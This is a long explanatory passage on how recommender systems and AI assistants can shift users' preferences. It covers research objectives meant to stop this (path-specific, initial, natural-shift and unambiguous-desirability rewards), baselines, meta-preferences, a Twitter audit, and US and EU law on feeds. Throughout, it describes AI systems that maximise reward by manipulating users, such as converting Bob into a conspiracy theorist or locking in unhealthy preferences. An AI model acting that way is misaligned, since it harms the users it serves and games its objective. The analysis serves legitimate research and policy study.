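They divide the system's environment into parts. They call a part delicate if it is hard to say what state it should be in, and if deliberate interference could easily do harm. A user's preferences are an example. Other parts are easier to write a reward for, such as the cost of the bandwidth that videos use. A path-specific objective counts the effects of an action on reward except those that pass through the delicate part. It scores action a by

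U(a, Z_ā)

where U is the total reward, Z is the delicate part, and Z_ā is the state Z would have been in if the system had taken a default action ā.

Suppose a true-crime video has a 50% chance of a click tonight and would also change Nora's tastes enough to add 0.1 clicks on each of the next ten evenings. A cooking video has a 60% chance of a click and wouldn't change her tastes. An ordinary long-horizon system scores true crime at 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 and cooking at 0.6, so it shows true crime. With a path-specific objective, the extra clicks don't count because they result from her changed tastes. True crime then scores 0.5 and cooking 0.6, so the system shows cooking.

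Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the idea with a robot rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 and the short path earns 10, but someone is standing on the short one. An ordinary robot pushes the person into the river and collects 10. A robot with a path-specific objective evaluates the short path as if the person were still standing there, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, the robot takes the short path. A path-specific feed would likewise gain nothing by turning Nora into a true-crime viewer, but if she became one for any reason, it would serve her true crime.

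To use the method, designers have to estimate how the delicate part would have developed by default. They can simulate a trusted policy, assume a rule for how preferences usually drift, or hold preferences at their present values. Beyond a single step, experiments alone can't provide this estimate, so designers need a simulation or further assumptions. An experiment can show Nora a video or withhold it, but it can't show her the video and also give her the later preferences of someone who never saw it.

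Farquhar and colleagues tried all three estimates in the simulated news service that Krueger and colleagues had built, treating interests as delicate and loyalty to the service as fair to influence. Each version slowed the drift in users' interests without a meaningful loss of accuracy, but none stopped it. Even a recommender that picked articles at random caused some drift, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw. Accurate recommenders caused more drift because they showed users the same topics more often.

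The method therefore makes people safe only if side effects are unlikely to harm them, a condition Farquhar and colleagues call stability. They compare it to a puzzle box that opens when someone presses the right spots but survives careless handling. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think for themselves and are subject to many competing influences. The null results on partisan hostility from Facebook and YouTube are consistent with this. Someone's taste in an unfamiliar genre looks less stable, since mere exposure can easily increase liking for new things. Farquhar and colleagues also point out that the method would fail completely if the content a person finds most interesting also happened to radicalise her, because a system with no incentive to change her would still show it.

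### Whose preferences should count

Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper shows that scoring a policy by a person's initial preferences, or by those she would otherwise have had, can go wrong in each case, though both seem to protect her from a system that profits by changing her. The paper compares eight objectives. One is real-time reward, which favoured turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The table shows what the other seven recommend in three of the paper's examples. These involve Bob, Diana (the tired woman whom an AI trainer could nudge to exercise), and a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate it.

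| Objective | Bob | Diana | Would-be poet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final reward | Expose him | Nudge her | Push him |
| Initial reward | Leave him | Leave her | Push him |
| Natural-shift reward | Leave him | Leave her | Push him |
| Constrained real-time reward | Leave him | Leave her | Leave him |
| Myopic reward | Leave him | Leave her | Push him |
| Privileged reward | Depends on the chosen state | Depends on the chosen state | Depends on the chosen state |
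| Unambiguous desirability | Leave him | Leave her | Leave him |

*Final reward* scores everything by the preferences the person ends up with. The argument for it is that people often understand their lives better in retrospect. But it ignores any objections the person had before the system changed them. Over a single step, exposing Bob scores 100, because he has become a conspiracy theorist by the time he judges it, while leaving him alone scores 10.

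*Initial reward* uses the preferences a person starts with. This protects Bob if he starts in his natural state. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the highest-scoring policy keeps him one and wins him back if he loses interest. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob again every few months might not help, since he would keep asking for more of the same. They also describe a therapy chatbot trained on what a client wants at the start. If the client endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may encourage them, even if he would have come to question them on his own.

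Initial reward can give a system a reason to change the preferences it is meant to respect. The would-be poet starts out valuing a life of poetry, so the policy that maximizes initial reward pushes him into it. Once there, he scores each further step at −10, but initial reward still uses only his original preferences.

*Natural-shift reward* avoids some lock-in by using the preferences a person would probably have had at each moment without the system. The assistant would still push the poet, because he would have kept his ambition without it. This reward also doesn't credit the system for helping people develop better preferences than they would have reached alone.

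*Constrained real-time reward* allows only policies that don't alter the natural course of a person's preferences at all, and picks the one that best satisfies her preferences as they evolve. In most of the paper's examples, only doing nothing qualifies. A feed would have a similar problem, since almost any selection changes somebody's tastes slightly.

*Myopic reward* considers only the next step, so it has the drawbacks of short horizons described earlier. It can also be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. In 2016, YouTube's recommender picked each video by predicted watch time for the whole session. Carroll and colleagues prove that if a company keeps retraining such a system on the results of its own picks, and its predictions become accurate enough, the system ends up with the same policy as a long-horizon one. Real predictions are less accurate and audiences keep changing, so it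 is unknown how closely this result describes existing feeds.

*Privileged reward* treats one state of mind as the correct one, such as that of a calm and fully informed person, but someone has to choose that state. For Diana, the choice is between her energetic self, who welcomes the nudges, and her tired self, who may be entitled to stay on the couch. Choosing well may not be enough, because the best way to satisfy the chosen preferences can be to change the person so that they no longer hold them, as with the poet.

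*Unambiguous desirability* avoids choosing. A policy passes if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing) for every θ

where EU_θ(π) is the total score that the person would expect to give policy π if she judged it throughout from state of mind θ. The system then picks a passing policy that no other passing policy beats, meaning that none is at least as good from every state of mind and better from one. In the paper's example, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The stuck Taylor, the cook and the teacher would all agree that staying stuck is worst, so the system may encourage either career.

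Agreement like that is rare. Diana's tired self objects to the nudges, so the system doesn't nudge her and she stays on the couch. The rule also covers every state of mind that any policy could produce, including those that only a terrible policy would. If Bob asked for help avoiding conspiracy videos, the system might have to refuse because he would object to that help if he had become a conspiracy theorist.

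These examples prove that each objective can fail, but they don't show how often it would. Carroll and colleagues also assume that a designer already knows every score a person would give and how her preferences would change, so better data would not remove the disagreement between her earlier and later selves.

### Without which system?

Many of these methods face the problem noted earlier, that a feed has no obvious way to do nothing. Carroll and colleagues note in the 2024 paper that studies of whether platforms amplify some content have used several baselines. The most common is probably a chronological feed, and others include random recommendations, a different recommender and no platform at all.

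The choice can reverse the verdict. Suppose Nora's interest in true crime was 0.2 in September and 0.6 in March, and that somebody could find out what it would have been in March on four other courses:

| What Nora would have used | Interest in March | Apparent effect of her feed |
|---|---|---|
| A random feed | 0.3 | +0.3 |
| A chronological feed | 0.5 | +0.1 |
| A rival's feed | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| No platform | 0.2 | +0.4 |

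These figures are invented but plausible. The feed greatly increased her interest compared with no platform, but reduced it compared with the rival's feed.

A random feed reflects what is in the pool, even though nobody selects the videos. If 30% of the videos are true crime, about 30% of a random feed will be too. Creators may have made so many because the company's ranking used to favour them, in which case the baseline already includes part of the effect it is meant to measure. Random feeds also change people's preferences. In the 2022 simulation, users who saw them drifted away from their initial preferences, roughly opposite to the direction in which the unpenalised recommenders pushed them. The two safe shifts therefore conflicted, and a recommender that kept everyone's preferences fixed would have departed from the natural course.

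One advantage of a chronological feed is that researchers can assign real people to it, as they did in the Facebook and X trials. But it shows posts from the accounts a person follows, and Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithm had changed which accounts people followed. The feed would also be nearly empty for a new user who follows nobody.

A rival's feed may be the most realistic baseline, since someone who leaves one short-video app could well open another. But judging a company against its rivals excuses whatever the whole industry does. If every company pushed its users towards true crime equally hard, each could compare itself with the others and report no effect.

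Removing the platform takes away much more than the ranking, as it did for the people who left Facebook. It also matters whether the platform is removed only for Nora or for everyone. If her friends kept watching, they might persuade her to watch true crime anyway.

Different decisions need different baselines. An engineer choosing how to order the videos can reasonably compare two ranking rules, while Nora, deciding whether to install the app, should consider what her evenings would be like without it. A regulator can't determine from either comparison how much influence is too much. A company could give a true but misleading answer by publishing only the comparison that suits it, so reporting several would be more informative.

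### When the natural course is bad

Even a perfect estimate of what would have happened without the feed doesn't show that the outcome would have been good. Nora might have taken up online gambling. Someone who grows up among prejudiced neighbours may become more prejudiced every year if nothing intervenes. A feed that introduced them to other people's lives would move them far from their natural course, and a distance measure would count this the same as moving a tolerant person towards prejudice.

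Distance from the baseline is therefore more useful for flagging preference changes than for judging them. Carroll and colleagues use it roughly this way in the 2022 paper, accepting that no list of safe shifts will be complete and that the method will penalise some harmless policies. A company could investigate any feed that shifted people's preferences unusually far from the baseline, then decide on other grounds whether the change was acceptable. Building the penalty into training removes that second step, because the recommender then avoids good and bad changes alike.

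The problem is clearest when someone wants to change, as Nora did when she asked for a feed that would build her interest in mathematics. Suppose her preferences start at 0.8 for football and 0.1 for mathematics, and after six months they are 0.6 and 0.5. If the baseline is her initial preferences, every mathematics video she now enjoys adds 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 to the distance. If the feed had failed to change her preferences at all, the distance would be zero. Using a random feed as the baseline has the same problem, because it would probably have taught her little mathematics.

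A path-specific objective that treated all Nora's preferences as delicate would give the feed no incentive to do what she asked. Its designers could exempt her interest in mathematics and protect the rest. The feed would then be rewarded for building that interest, but not for making her dependent on the app or bored with her friends. Unambiguous desirability would probably block the feed, because in some possible future Nora hates mathematics. Initial reward might allow it, but only if her scores at the start reflected her wish to change as well as her enjoyment of each video. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge in the 2024 paper that their framework can express such a wish only indirectly, because people in it score the system's actions, not the change from one set of preferences to another.

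The distance formula could still be useful if the safe course were the one Nora requested. Suppose she had hoped to reach 0.7 for football and 0.4 for mathematics, and the feed took her to 0.2 and 0.9. Each mathematics video would then add 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, a sign that the feed had gone well past what she wanted. But the standard would then be Nora's request rather than a forecast of what she would have become without the feed.

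## Judging a preference change by what the user endorses

Nora asked for a mathematics feed because she enjoyed football far more than probability and wanted that to change. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) calls such a wish a meta-preference, meaning a preference about which preferences to have or how they should change. Someone may love a film, or dislike exercise, and wish she didn't. People also care about what causes a change. Nora might welcome a taste she acquired by studying but resent the same taste if a company gave it to her without permission.

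Ashton and Franklin argue that any remedy for manipulative feeds must take meta-preferences into account. They criticise both path-specific objectives and Carroll and colleagues' safe shifts for leaving meta-preferences out. Suppose the same feed gives Nora and her neighbour the same new interest in mathematics. Nora had hoped for it, but her neighbour had wanted to keep his evenings for the piano. The change has the same cause and size in both people, so cause and size can't explain why only Nora welcomes it.

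This shows that a feed needs some information about meta-preferences, but not that following them is enough. Ashton and Franklin think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences. A nearby burger restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy. But they accept that a recommender could change a user's meta-preferences first and then change her preferences with her approval. They don't know how hard this would be. Judging a change by the user's approval therefore depends heavily on when she gives it and what she knows at the time.

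### Asking before the change

Ashton and Franklin suggest that if a recommender could predict how an item would change a user, it could ask her permission before showing the item. They compare this to film classification, which warns viewers about a film's content so that they can avoid reactions they don't want.

One difficulty is that feeds can change people in small steps. Nora's interest in true crime rose from 0.2 to 0.6. If forty videos had each raised it by 0.01, she might have agreed to every step without agreeing to the total. The company would have to ask her about the total change over the winter, which it could only forecast.

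Nora may also be unable to judge a future she hasn't experienced. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some experiences, such as becoming a parent, change what people care about in ways they can't fully imagine beforehand. A new viewing habit is a much smaller change, but someone who has never enjoyed mathematics still knows little about what enjoying it would be like. Requiring prior approval would also rule out welcome changes that people never asked for, such as the love of cooking Nora got from her grandmother as a child.

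A system that holds to a person's earlier wishes can also stop her from moving on. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model this for personal AI assistants. Each assistant keeps an estimate, M, of its user's values, V, and updates it at every step:

M_next = (1 − λ)M + λV

Here λ is how fast the assistant learns. The assistant also pulls the user's preference V towards its estimate M by α(M − V), where α is the strength of its influence. Suppose an assistant with λ = 0.1 and α = 0.25 has recorded Nora's interest in mathematics as 0.2, but her interest has since grown to 0.6. The assistant lowers her interest by 0.1 and raises its own estimate only to 0.24. Tomašev and colleagues find that a fixed pull can keep people from adapting when circumstances change, but they assume the pull in their model and do not measure it in real users.

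### Approval that the change produced

By March, Nora knows from experience what it is like to watch true crime every evening, but she judges it with tastes that the feed helped to form. Bob, too, approved of conspiracy videos once they had converted him.

Paul and Cass Sunstein examined this problem for nudges in *As Judged by Themselves* (2019). Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler had proposed that nudges should make people better off as judged by themselves. Paul and Sunstein point out that this standard may give no clear answer when a nudge changes the person who does the judging. Suppose an employer enrols Nora in a running club by default. She would rather stay at home, but six months later she is a keen runner and glad she was enrolled. If she hadn't been, she might have been just as glad to have stayed at home. She would then approve of whichever default the employer chose,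 so the employer can't use her later approval to choose between them.

Later disapproval is more informative than later approval. If, in March, Nora regrets her new taste, the feed has failed to satisfy even the person it shaped. If she is glad of it, she may have gained something valuable, or she may have lost the tastes that would have made her object.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) offers a way to avoid leaving the decision to a single self. As Tomašev and colleagues summarise it, a person whose values change should decide using a weighted combination of her past, present and future selves' values. Suppose September Nora scores a winter of true crime at 2, and March Nora, who has come to love it, scores it at 9. Both would score a winter of cooking at 7. If September Nora has 60% of the weight, true crime scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 9 = 4.8, which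 is lower than cooking. If she has 20%, true crime scores 7.6, which is higher.

Pettigrew's theory is about how people should choose for themselves. A company that applied it would have to choose the weights for Nora, and it could change the result by making her later self more enthusiastic. If Nora's March self scored true crime at 15, true crime would win by 7.2 to 7 even with 60% of the weight on her September self.

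### Knowing where a taste came from

Another approach is to ask Nora whether she endorses the change once she knows how it happened. The philosopher John Christman proposed a test of this kind in 1991. Roughly, a desire is a person's own if she would not have resisted its development had she paid attention to the process, provided nothing impaired her ability to reflect. Someone could tell Nora that the feed put true crime first because it kept her watching. If she still endorses her taste, her approval at least doesn't depend on not knowing how the feed shaped it.

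This test can expose influence that works only while it is secret, but it still relies on March Nora's judgment, and the feed may have changed her view of feeds as well as her view of true crime. She may also say that the origin of a taste doesn't matter, and she could be right, since people often come to love a hobby they took up to impress someone. In practice, nobody could tell her exactly how much the feed contributed, and the company would probably write the explanation.

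*Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2025) combines approval and knowledge in an account of authenticity under algorithmic filtering. One part of authenticity is volitional alignment, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's idea of acting on desires one wants to have. Another is self-understanding. Brown describes a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents but, on reflection, wants to be a painter. She may realise this only when a colleague asks whether she always saw herself as a lawyer.

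Brown argues that feeds undermine volitional alignment because they rely on behaviour that reveals little about which desires people endorse. The log shows the same twelve seconds on a video whether the viewer enjoys such videos, thinks they are a waste of time, or paused to talk to her spouse.

But recommendations can also help people understand themselves. Brown cites the BBC journalist Ellie House, who realised she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters. A feed that showed her only what she had requested would probably have left them out.

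Feeds can mislead people about themselves too. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim whose feed contains many posts aimed at conservative Muslim women. Farah concludes that she behaves like a conservative, and she limits contact with her conservative relatives, although the feed was mainly based on where she lives. Brown therefore wants recommenders to show which similarities between users led to a recommendation, but acknowledges that engineers can't yet make the most complex systems do this.

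Volitional alignment would be a risky target for a feed because the feed could reach it in two ways. If Nora watches true crime and wishes she didn't, the feed could show her less of it or lead her to stop minding. Either would bring her desires into line with each other.

### Limits on how a system may shape people

Kanwal and Tran propose rules for the whole process of change. They call their approach constructive alignment. Because people partly form their preferences by interacting with AI systems, they argue, designers should govern that influence and not simply satisfy whatever preferences result. A system would pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being, subject to five conditions:

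- *inner coherence*: her immediate wants, goals, commitments and values do not end up in lasting conflict
- *reflective endorsement*: she does not reject the course of events when she looks back at the end
- *bounded influence*: the system does not move her preferences too far from a baseline
- *epistemic integrity*: factual errors that affect her preferences do not grow
- *empowerment under uncertainty*: the less certain the system is about what she wants, the more it keeps her options open.

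Kanwal and Tran judge reflective endorsement by the person's final preferences, so Bob's conversion could satisfy that condition. The bounded influence condition might still rule it out. At each step, the system measures the distance between the person's expected preferences and the baseline, and it must keep each distance within a maximum and their total within a budget.

Suppose Nora's interest in true crime is 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.35 and 0.4 above the baseline in six successive months. With a maximum of 0.25 and a budget of 1.2, the feed exceeds the maximum in the fourth month and the budget in the sixth. Kanwal and Tran describe the maximum as a limit on the speed of change, but it limits her distance from the baseline. A feed could move her by 0.24 in a month without exceeding the maximum, but would exceed it by moving her 0.26 over two years.

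The paper calls the five conditions meta-preferences, although its authors chose them and Nora might choose others. It accepts that its list is not the only correct one, and it leaves the baseline and the limits open. For education, it suggests comparing the system with a human tutor, which would allow Nora's mathematics feed to change her more. The paper is a proposal and reports no test on a working system.

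### Ranking by what people say they want

Platforms could give more weight to users' own judgments without first solving these problems. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* reports an audit of Twitter by Smitha Milli and colleagues. For each of 806 users in February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like them. The table shows how the engagement-ranked tweets differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations.

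| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the opposing political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader's feelings about the opposing side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets (political tweets) | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments found that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the platform. But users wanted the tweets it chose only slightly more than those in the chronological feed, and they wanted its political tweets less than the chronological feed's.

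Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on stated preferences. For each user, they scored about twenty tweets, giving each one 1 point if the user wanted more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not. The ten highest-scoring tweets made up the feed. It contained less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility than the engagement feed. But partisanship fell almost entirely because the feed showed fewer tweets from the other side. Hostility fell because there were fewer attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common.

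Breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility greatly reduced hostile content and avoided this extra tilt towards the user's own side. But it also imposed a standard that the users had not chosen.

Nobody used these simulated feeds, and a real platform would have far more than twenty tweets to choose from. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The survey asked what content people wanted but didn't ask about their meta-preferences. Someone might sincerely want to see more attacks on the other party and also wish she enjoyed them less.

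According to *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022), companies widely abandoned recommenders that used people's ratings because those recommenders predicted behaviour less well. That is a weak reason to distrust ratings if what people do can differ from what they want on reflection, as seems to have happened on Twitter.

### Users who steer their feeds

Many users already try to influence their feeds through what they click. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, using a music player they had built. They analysed the behaviour of 657 people, who each listened for two five-minute sessions. The player chose songs at random throughout, regardless of what they did. Before the second session, the researchers told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give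 more weight to listening time. The first group used likes and dislikes 1.9 times as much as the second.

Half the participants also expected personalised recommendations at the end, and this half behaved differently from the rest on almost every measure. Cen and colleagues take this as evidence that people were trying to get better recommendations and not just doing what the researchers seemed to want. Nearly half the participants reported similar tactics on real platforms. Some ignored content they liked so they wouldn't see too much of it, and some kept separate accounts for different moods.

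These tactics work only if users guess correctly how the algorithm responds. They also make behaviour harder to interpret. Nora might skip a true-crime video because it bores her, or because she would enjoy it but doesn't want her feed to fill up with similar videos.

*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models how much foresight users need for such steering, using two selves like those of Kleinberg and colleagues. The deliberative self decides whether to watch a video, and the impulsive self determines for how long. Suppose a true-crime video is worth 8 to Nora's deliberative self and a cooking video is worth 10, but she watches true crime for twice as long. A feed that maximises engagement will therefore recommend true crime. She can steer it towards cooking by refusing true crime, but she loses the 8 she would have gained from watching it.

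If enough other users want true crime to make it the feed's default, Nora will refuse it only if she looks further ahead than

r_b / (r_b − r_a)

where r_b is the value of the video she prefers and r_a the value of the tempting one. Here the threshold is 10/(10 − 8) = 5 videos. Over T videos, watching whatever appears gives her 8T. Refusing the first and getting cooking afterwards gives her 10(T − 1), which is more only when T is above 5. If she looks less far ahead, she keeps watching true crime.

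A small, costly signal makes steering easier. Suppose Nora can press a button to show that she isn't interested, at a cost of 1 to her. In Shirali's model, the threshold falls to

[10 − (8 × 0.5 − 1)] / (10 − 8) = 3.5

where 0.5 is the time a cooking video holds her divided by the time a true-crime video does.

The model uses no data from real users. It assumes that Nora knows what each video is worth to her and that her interests stay fixed during a session. But the formula suggests that steering could become harder as her tastes shift from one session to the next. If the value of true crime to her rose to 9, the threshold without the button would double to 10 videos. If it rose above 10, she would no longer want to steer away from true crime.

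### Controls and competing recommenders

Explicit controls could spare users this guesswork. Brown discusses both surveys and recommenders that users can instruct in conversation. Nora could ask such a recommender to introduce her gradually to probability, and later tell it to stop. Stray and colleagues note that many users don't see the value of the controls they already have. Brown replies that this applies to existing controls, such as a button for seeing fewer posts of one kind, and may not apply to more ambitious ones.

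If people saw only what they asked for, they might discover less about themselves. Brown suggests that a recommender could tell users what it has inferred about them and ask whether they want more of it. Ashton and Franklin make a similar proposal, in which a system that has inferred that a user likes 1970s musicals asks whether the user agrees.

Users could also choose between competing recommenders. In 2021 the political scientist Francis Fukuyama proposed that platforms let outside services, known as middleware, curate their users' feeds. As Brown explains, Nora might then choose a filter from a non-profit coalition of universities that vouches for its sources.

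Competition would let Nora leave a recommender whose effects she disliked. But that recommender would have helped form the tastes she used to choose its replacement, so she might prefer a rival that offered even more true crime. The rivals could also all be trained to maximize engagement. The choice would protect her more if she made it before months of recommendations had shaped her tastes.

### When the answers are shaped too

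Surveys, controls and competing recommenders all rely on people to say or choose what they want. A critic could object that these answers are as unreliable as clicks. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) notes that using a recommender can help shape a user's preferences, so a feed may influence the answers she later gives. The wording of a question matters too. Kanwal and Tran cite research in which people were more favourable to a medical treatment when they read its survival rate rather than the equivalent death rate. And someone who has adapted to a narrow feed may say she wants nothing else.

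Random errors are the easier part of the problem. If each of Nora's answers had a 70% chance of matching her considered view, and the errors were independent, the majority of five answers would match it about 84% of the time. Varying the wording would reduce the effect of any one phrasing. Clicks are noisy too, and the Twitter audit suggests that people's answers contain information missing from their engagement.

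Asking Nora more often in March can't correct for the feed's influence, because five answers would only describe her new taste more accurately. A platform could ask new users what they hope to get from their feed, save the answers, and show them again months later beside a summary of what they have watched. Nora would still judge the change in March, but she would know what she had wanted in September. An independent organisation could ask the questions so that the company couldn't choose wording that favoured its feed.

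A desire is also not necessarily suspect just because a question helped form it. The colleague's question helped Brown's lawyer form her wish to paint, but she could still think it over, discuss it with friends and decide against it.

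## How the law separates design from speech

A court can't easily decide whether Nora endorses her taste for true crime. It needs a provable harm and a company legally responsible for it. Lawsuits over feeds therefore tend to depend on whether the harm comes from the videos or from how the company built the feed. In the United States, the answer can determine whether a case reaches a jury.

### Curation as protected expression

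American platforms have two legal protections. The First Amendment limits the government's power to regulate speech. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, generally prevents people from suing an online service as the publisher of material that others supplied.

The leading case on curation is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024). Florida and Texas had limited how large platforms could remove or demote posts, and NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, challenged both laws. The majority reasoned that a company compiling other people's speech into a feed is expressing itself, much as a newspaper editor does, so a state may not make it carry messages it prefers to exclude. The Court sent both cases back to the lower courts because they had not examined everything the laws covered.

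The NetChoice majority considered feeds that apply a company's own standards, such as rules against hate speech. In a footnote, it left open whether the First Amendment protects feeds whose algorithms respond only to users' behaviour. Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised the same question in a concurrence excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Four Justices in Netchoice Flag Question Whether First Amendment Protects AI-Curated Materials*. She reasoned that if people decide to remove posts promoting a candidate and write an algorithm to find them, the algorithm carries out their judgement and the First Amendment protects it. She was less sure about an algorithm that shows each user whatever it predicts that user will like.

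Lawyers disagree about how broadly the ruling applies. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) reads it as giving platforms a right to promote or demote posts as they choose. The privacy group EPIC thinks the ruling protects a narrow class of activities, and that a state with a valid interest may regulate even those.

Nora's feed doesn't fit clearly on either side of the footnote's distinction. Moderators first apply the company's standards by removing banned material, and the system then ranks what remains by her predicted responses. The company could argue that choosing the weights in the scoring formula is also an editorial judgement, since a heavier penalty for videos she is likely to hide changes what she sees. A state could reply that the weights apply to her responses and not to the videos' messages. If every video argued the opposite and Nora reacted in the same way, the order would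 stay the same.

### State laws on addictive feeds

California tested this argument with SB 976, a 2024 law that bars platforms from showing minors feeds ranked using information about them unless a parent agrees. NetChoice sued, and EPIC (2025) filed a brief arguing that algorithms built to maximise engagement select posts based on users' behaviour, regardless of the posts' message, which would mean the law doesn't regulate expression.

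In September 2025 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit refused to block this part of the law. It held that whether a feed is expressive depends on facts that vary between platforms, so NetChoice could not settle the question for all its members at once. TikTok, Meta and Google have since brought their own challenges, and EPIC (2026) repeated its argument in those cases. EPIC (2026) made the argument again in a separate case, *NetChoice v. Wilson*, conceding that content moderation can be expressive but denying that using surveillance data to build addictive feeds is.

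SB 976 uses a test of control, so the state has to prove only that the platform supplied a feed to a child without a parent's consent, not that the feed deceived or harmed that particular child. This makes the First Amendment question more pressing, because the law restricts harmless feeds along with harmful ones.

### Whose speech a feed is

*Anderson v. TikTok* shows why platforms may not always want courts to treat their feeds as speech. Ten-year-old Nylah Anderson died after TikTok's recommendations showed her videos of a choking dare. Her mother sued, and a trial judge dismissed the case under Section 230. In August 2024 the Third Circuit Court of Appeals revived much of the case. Relying on *Moody*, the court held that the recommendations were TikTok's own speech and so fell outside Section 230, which protects platforms only from liability for what others say.

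The Federalist Society quotes the court's finding that TikTok's algorithm "is not based solely on a user's online inputs" but also uses age, other demographics and metadata. That finding distinguished TikTok's feed from the kind described in the *Moody* footnote, although neither a user's age nor her clicks are an editorial standard.

What protection a company gets therefore depends on how the court describes the feed:

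| Description of the feed | First Amendment | Section 230 |
|---|---|---|
| The platform's own speech | May protect the platform | Doesn't apply, according to *Anderson* |
| Other people's speech | Protects those speakers | Protects the platform |
| The design of a product | May not apply | May not apply |

AEI, a think tank, warns that some judges are using *Moody*, a victory for platforms, to deny platforms Section 230 protection. A New York appeals court rejected that approach in 2025 in *Patterson v. Meta*. Families of people murdered in a racist attack at a Buffalo supermarket had argued that recommendation algorithms helped radicalise the gunman. The court reasoned that the companies win under either of the table's first two descriptions, because Section 230 or the First Amendment would protect them.

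In a brief on the further appeal, TechFreedom (2026), a group that supports the platforms, describes algorithms as software that carries out a company's editorial and curatorial judgements. If that is right, a company shouldn't lose its protection by using software for work a human editor could do. But an editor usually knows what she has chosen, while perhaps nobody at the company knows that the feed is moving Nora towards true crime. Claimants have had more success with the table's third description, which treats the feed as a defective product.

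### The Los Angeles verdict

In the first such case to reach a jury, a 20-year-old woman identified in court papers as K.G.M. said she had become addicted to YouTube and Instagram as a child because of their design. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google responsible for her depression and anxiety (Michigan Public, *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million*, 2026).

The jurors found that both companies had designed their products negligently and that this contributed substantially to her condition. According to the legal newspaper Daily Journal, they awarded $3 million in compensation, 70% of it from Meta and 30% from Google. They also found malice and added $3 million in punitive damages, of which Meta owed $2.1 million. Good Morning America reports that the jury answered yes to every question on negligence and failure to warn, by ten votes to two.

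Negligence depends on whether a reasonably careful company would have foreseen the danger and acted on it, and nobody has to identify a false statement. Failure to warn is closer to deception, but it can also apply to a feed that makes no statements, because the company is at fault for not disclosing the danger.

The companies asked for a new trial, arguing that Section 230 protected them, but Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused in June. CNA's *Google and Meta denied new trial in youth social media addiction case* reports that she ruled that Section 230 doesn't address the companies' design choices and noted that the jury had repeatedly been told to ignore content. She found substantial evidence that Instagram's features had harmed K.G.M. regardless of the content it carried. Meta replied that the theory was an improper way around Section 230 and the First Amendment, and both companies planned to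 appeal.

### Can a jury ignore the content?

Meta's objection has some force, since nobody would get hooked on an endless scroll of blank screens. Suppose a teenager would watch for these lengths of time each evening:

| | Autoplay off | Autoplay on |
|---|---|---|
| Dull videos | 5 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Appealing videos | 40 minutes | 60 minutes |

Autoplay adds 20 minutes of viewing when the videos are appealing but only 1 minute when they are dull. The extra 20 minutes therefore depend on both the feature and the content, and there is no correct way to divide them between the two. A jury doesn't need to divide them, because it can find that a feature contributed substantially to an injury even if something else was also necessary, as faulty brakes can contribute to a crash on a wet road. The Netflix experiment described earlier supports this reasoning, since turning off autoplay shortened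 viewing although the catalogue stayed the same.

Ranking is harder to separate from content than autoplay is, because a ranking system chooses content. Nora could sue over lost sleep by blaming autoplay, without mentioning true crime. To sue over her new taste, she would have to say which videos the feed kept choosing, and the company would answer that she was complaining about other people's speech. She would also need an injury. Depression counts as one, but a jury is unlikely to award damages for a change in taste from cooking to true crime.

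A verdict in one trial doesn't bind other courts, and this jury's answers don't show how much each feature mattered. Settlements have since limited the number of further rulings. According to Hindustan Times' *Meta reaches settlement in Mississippi teen’s social media addiction lawsuit*, the next two teenagers' cases chosen for trial ended in settlement or withdrawal. In October 2026 Meta settled another, which left Snap to face trial alone.

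In August, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims by nearly all US states and territories. News Anyway's *Meta Teen Social Media Settlement Brings Platform Overhaul and $17bn Penalty* (2026) describes the terms for users under 18, which include a default limit of two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram and options to use a chronological feed and turn off autoplay. Most of these changes concern time and control, and would apply whatever the teenagers were watching. The agreement also includes an ordinary rule against deception, which bars Meta from misleading the public about its safety tools.

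### Europe's rules on interfaces and risk

European regulators have less need to decide whether a feed is speech or design. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online platforms through several duties, which use different tests:

- Article 25 prohibits interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. This combines deception with impaired choice.
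- Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems and any options for changing them. This is a rule about openness, though it also supports control.
- Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling. This is a test of control.
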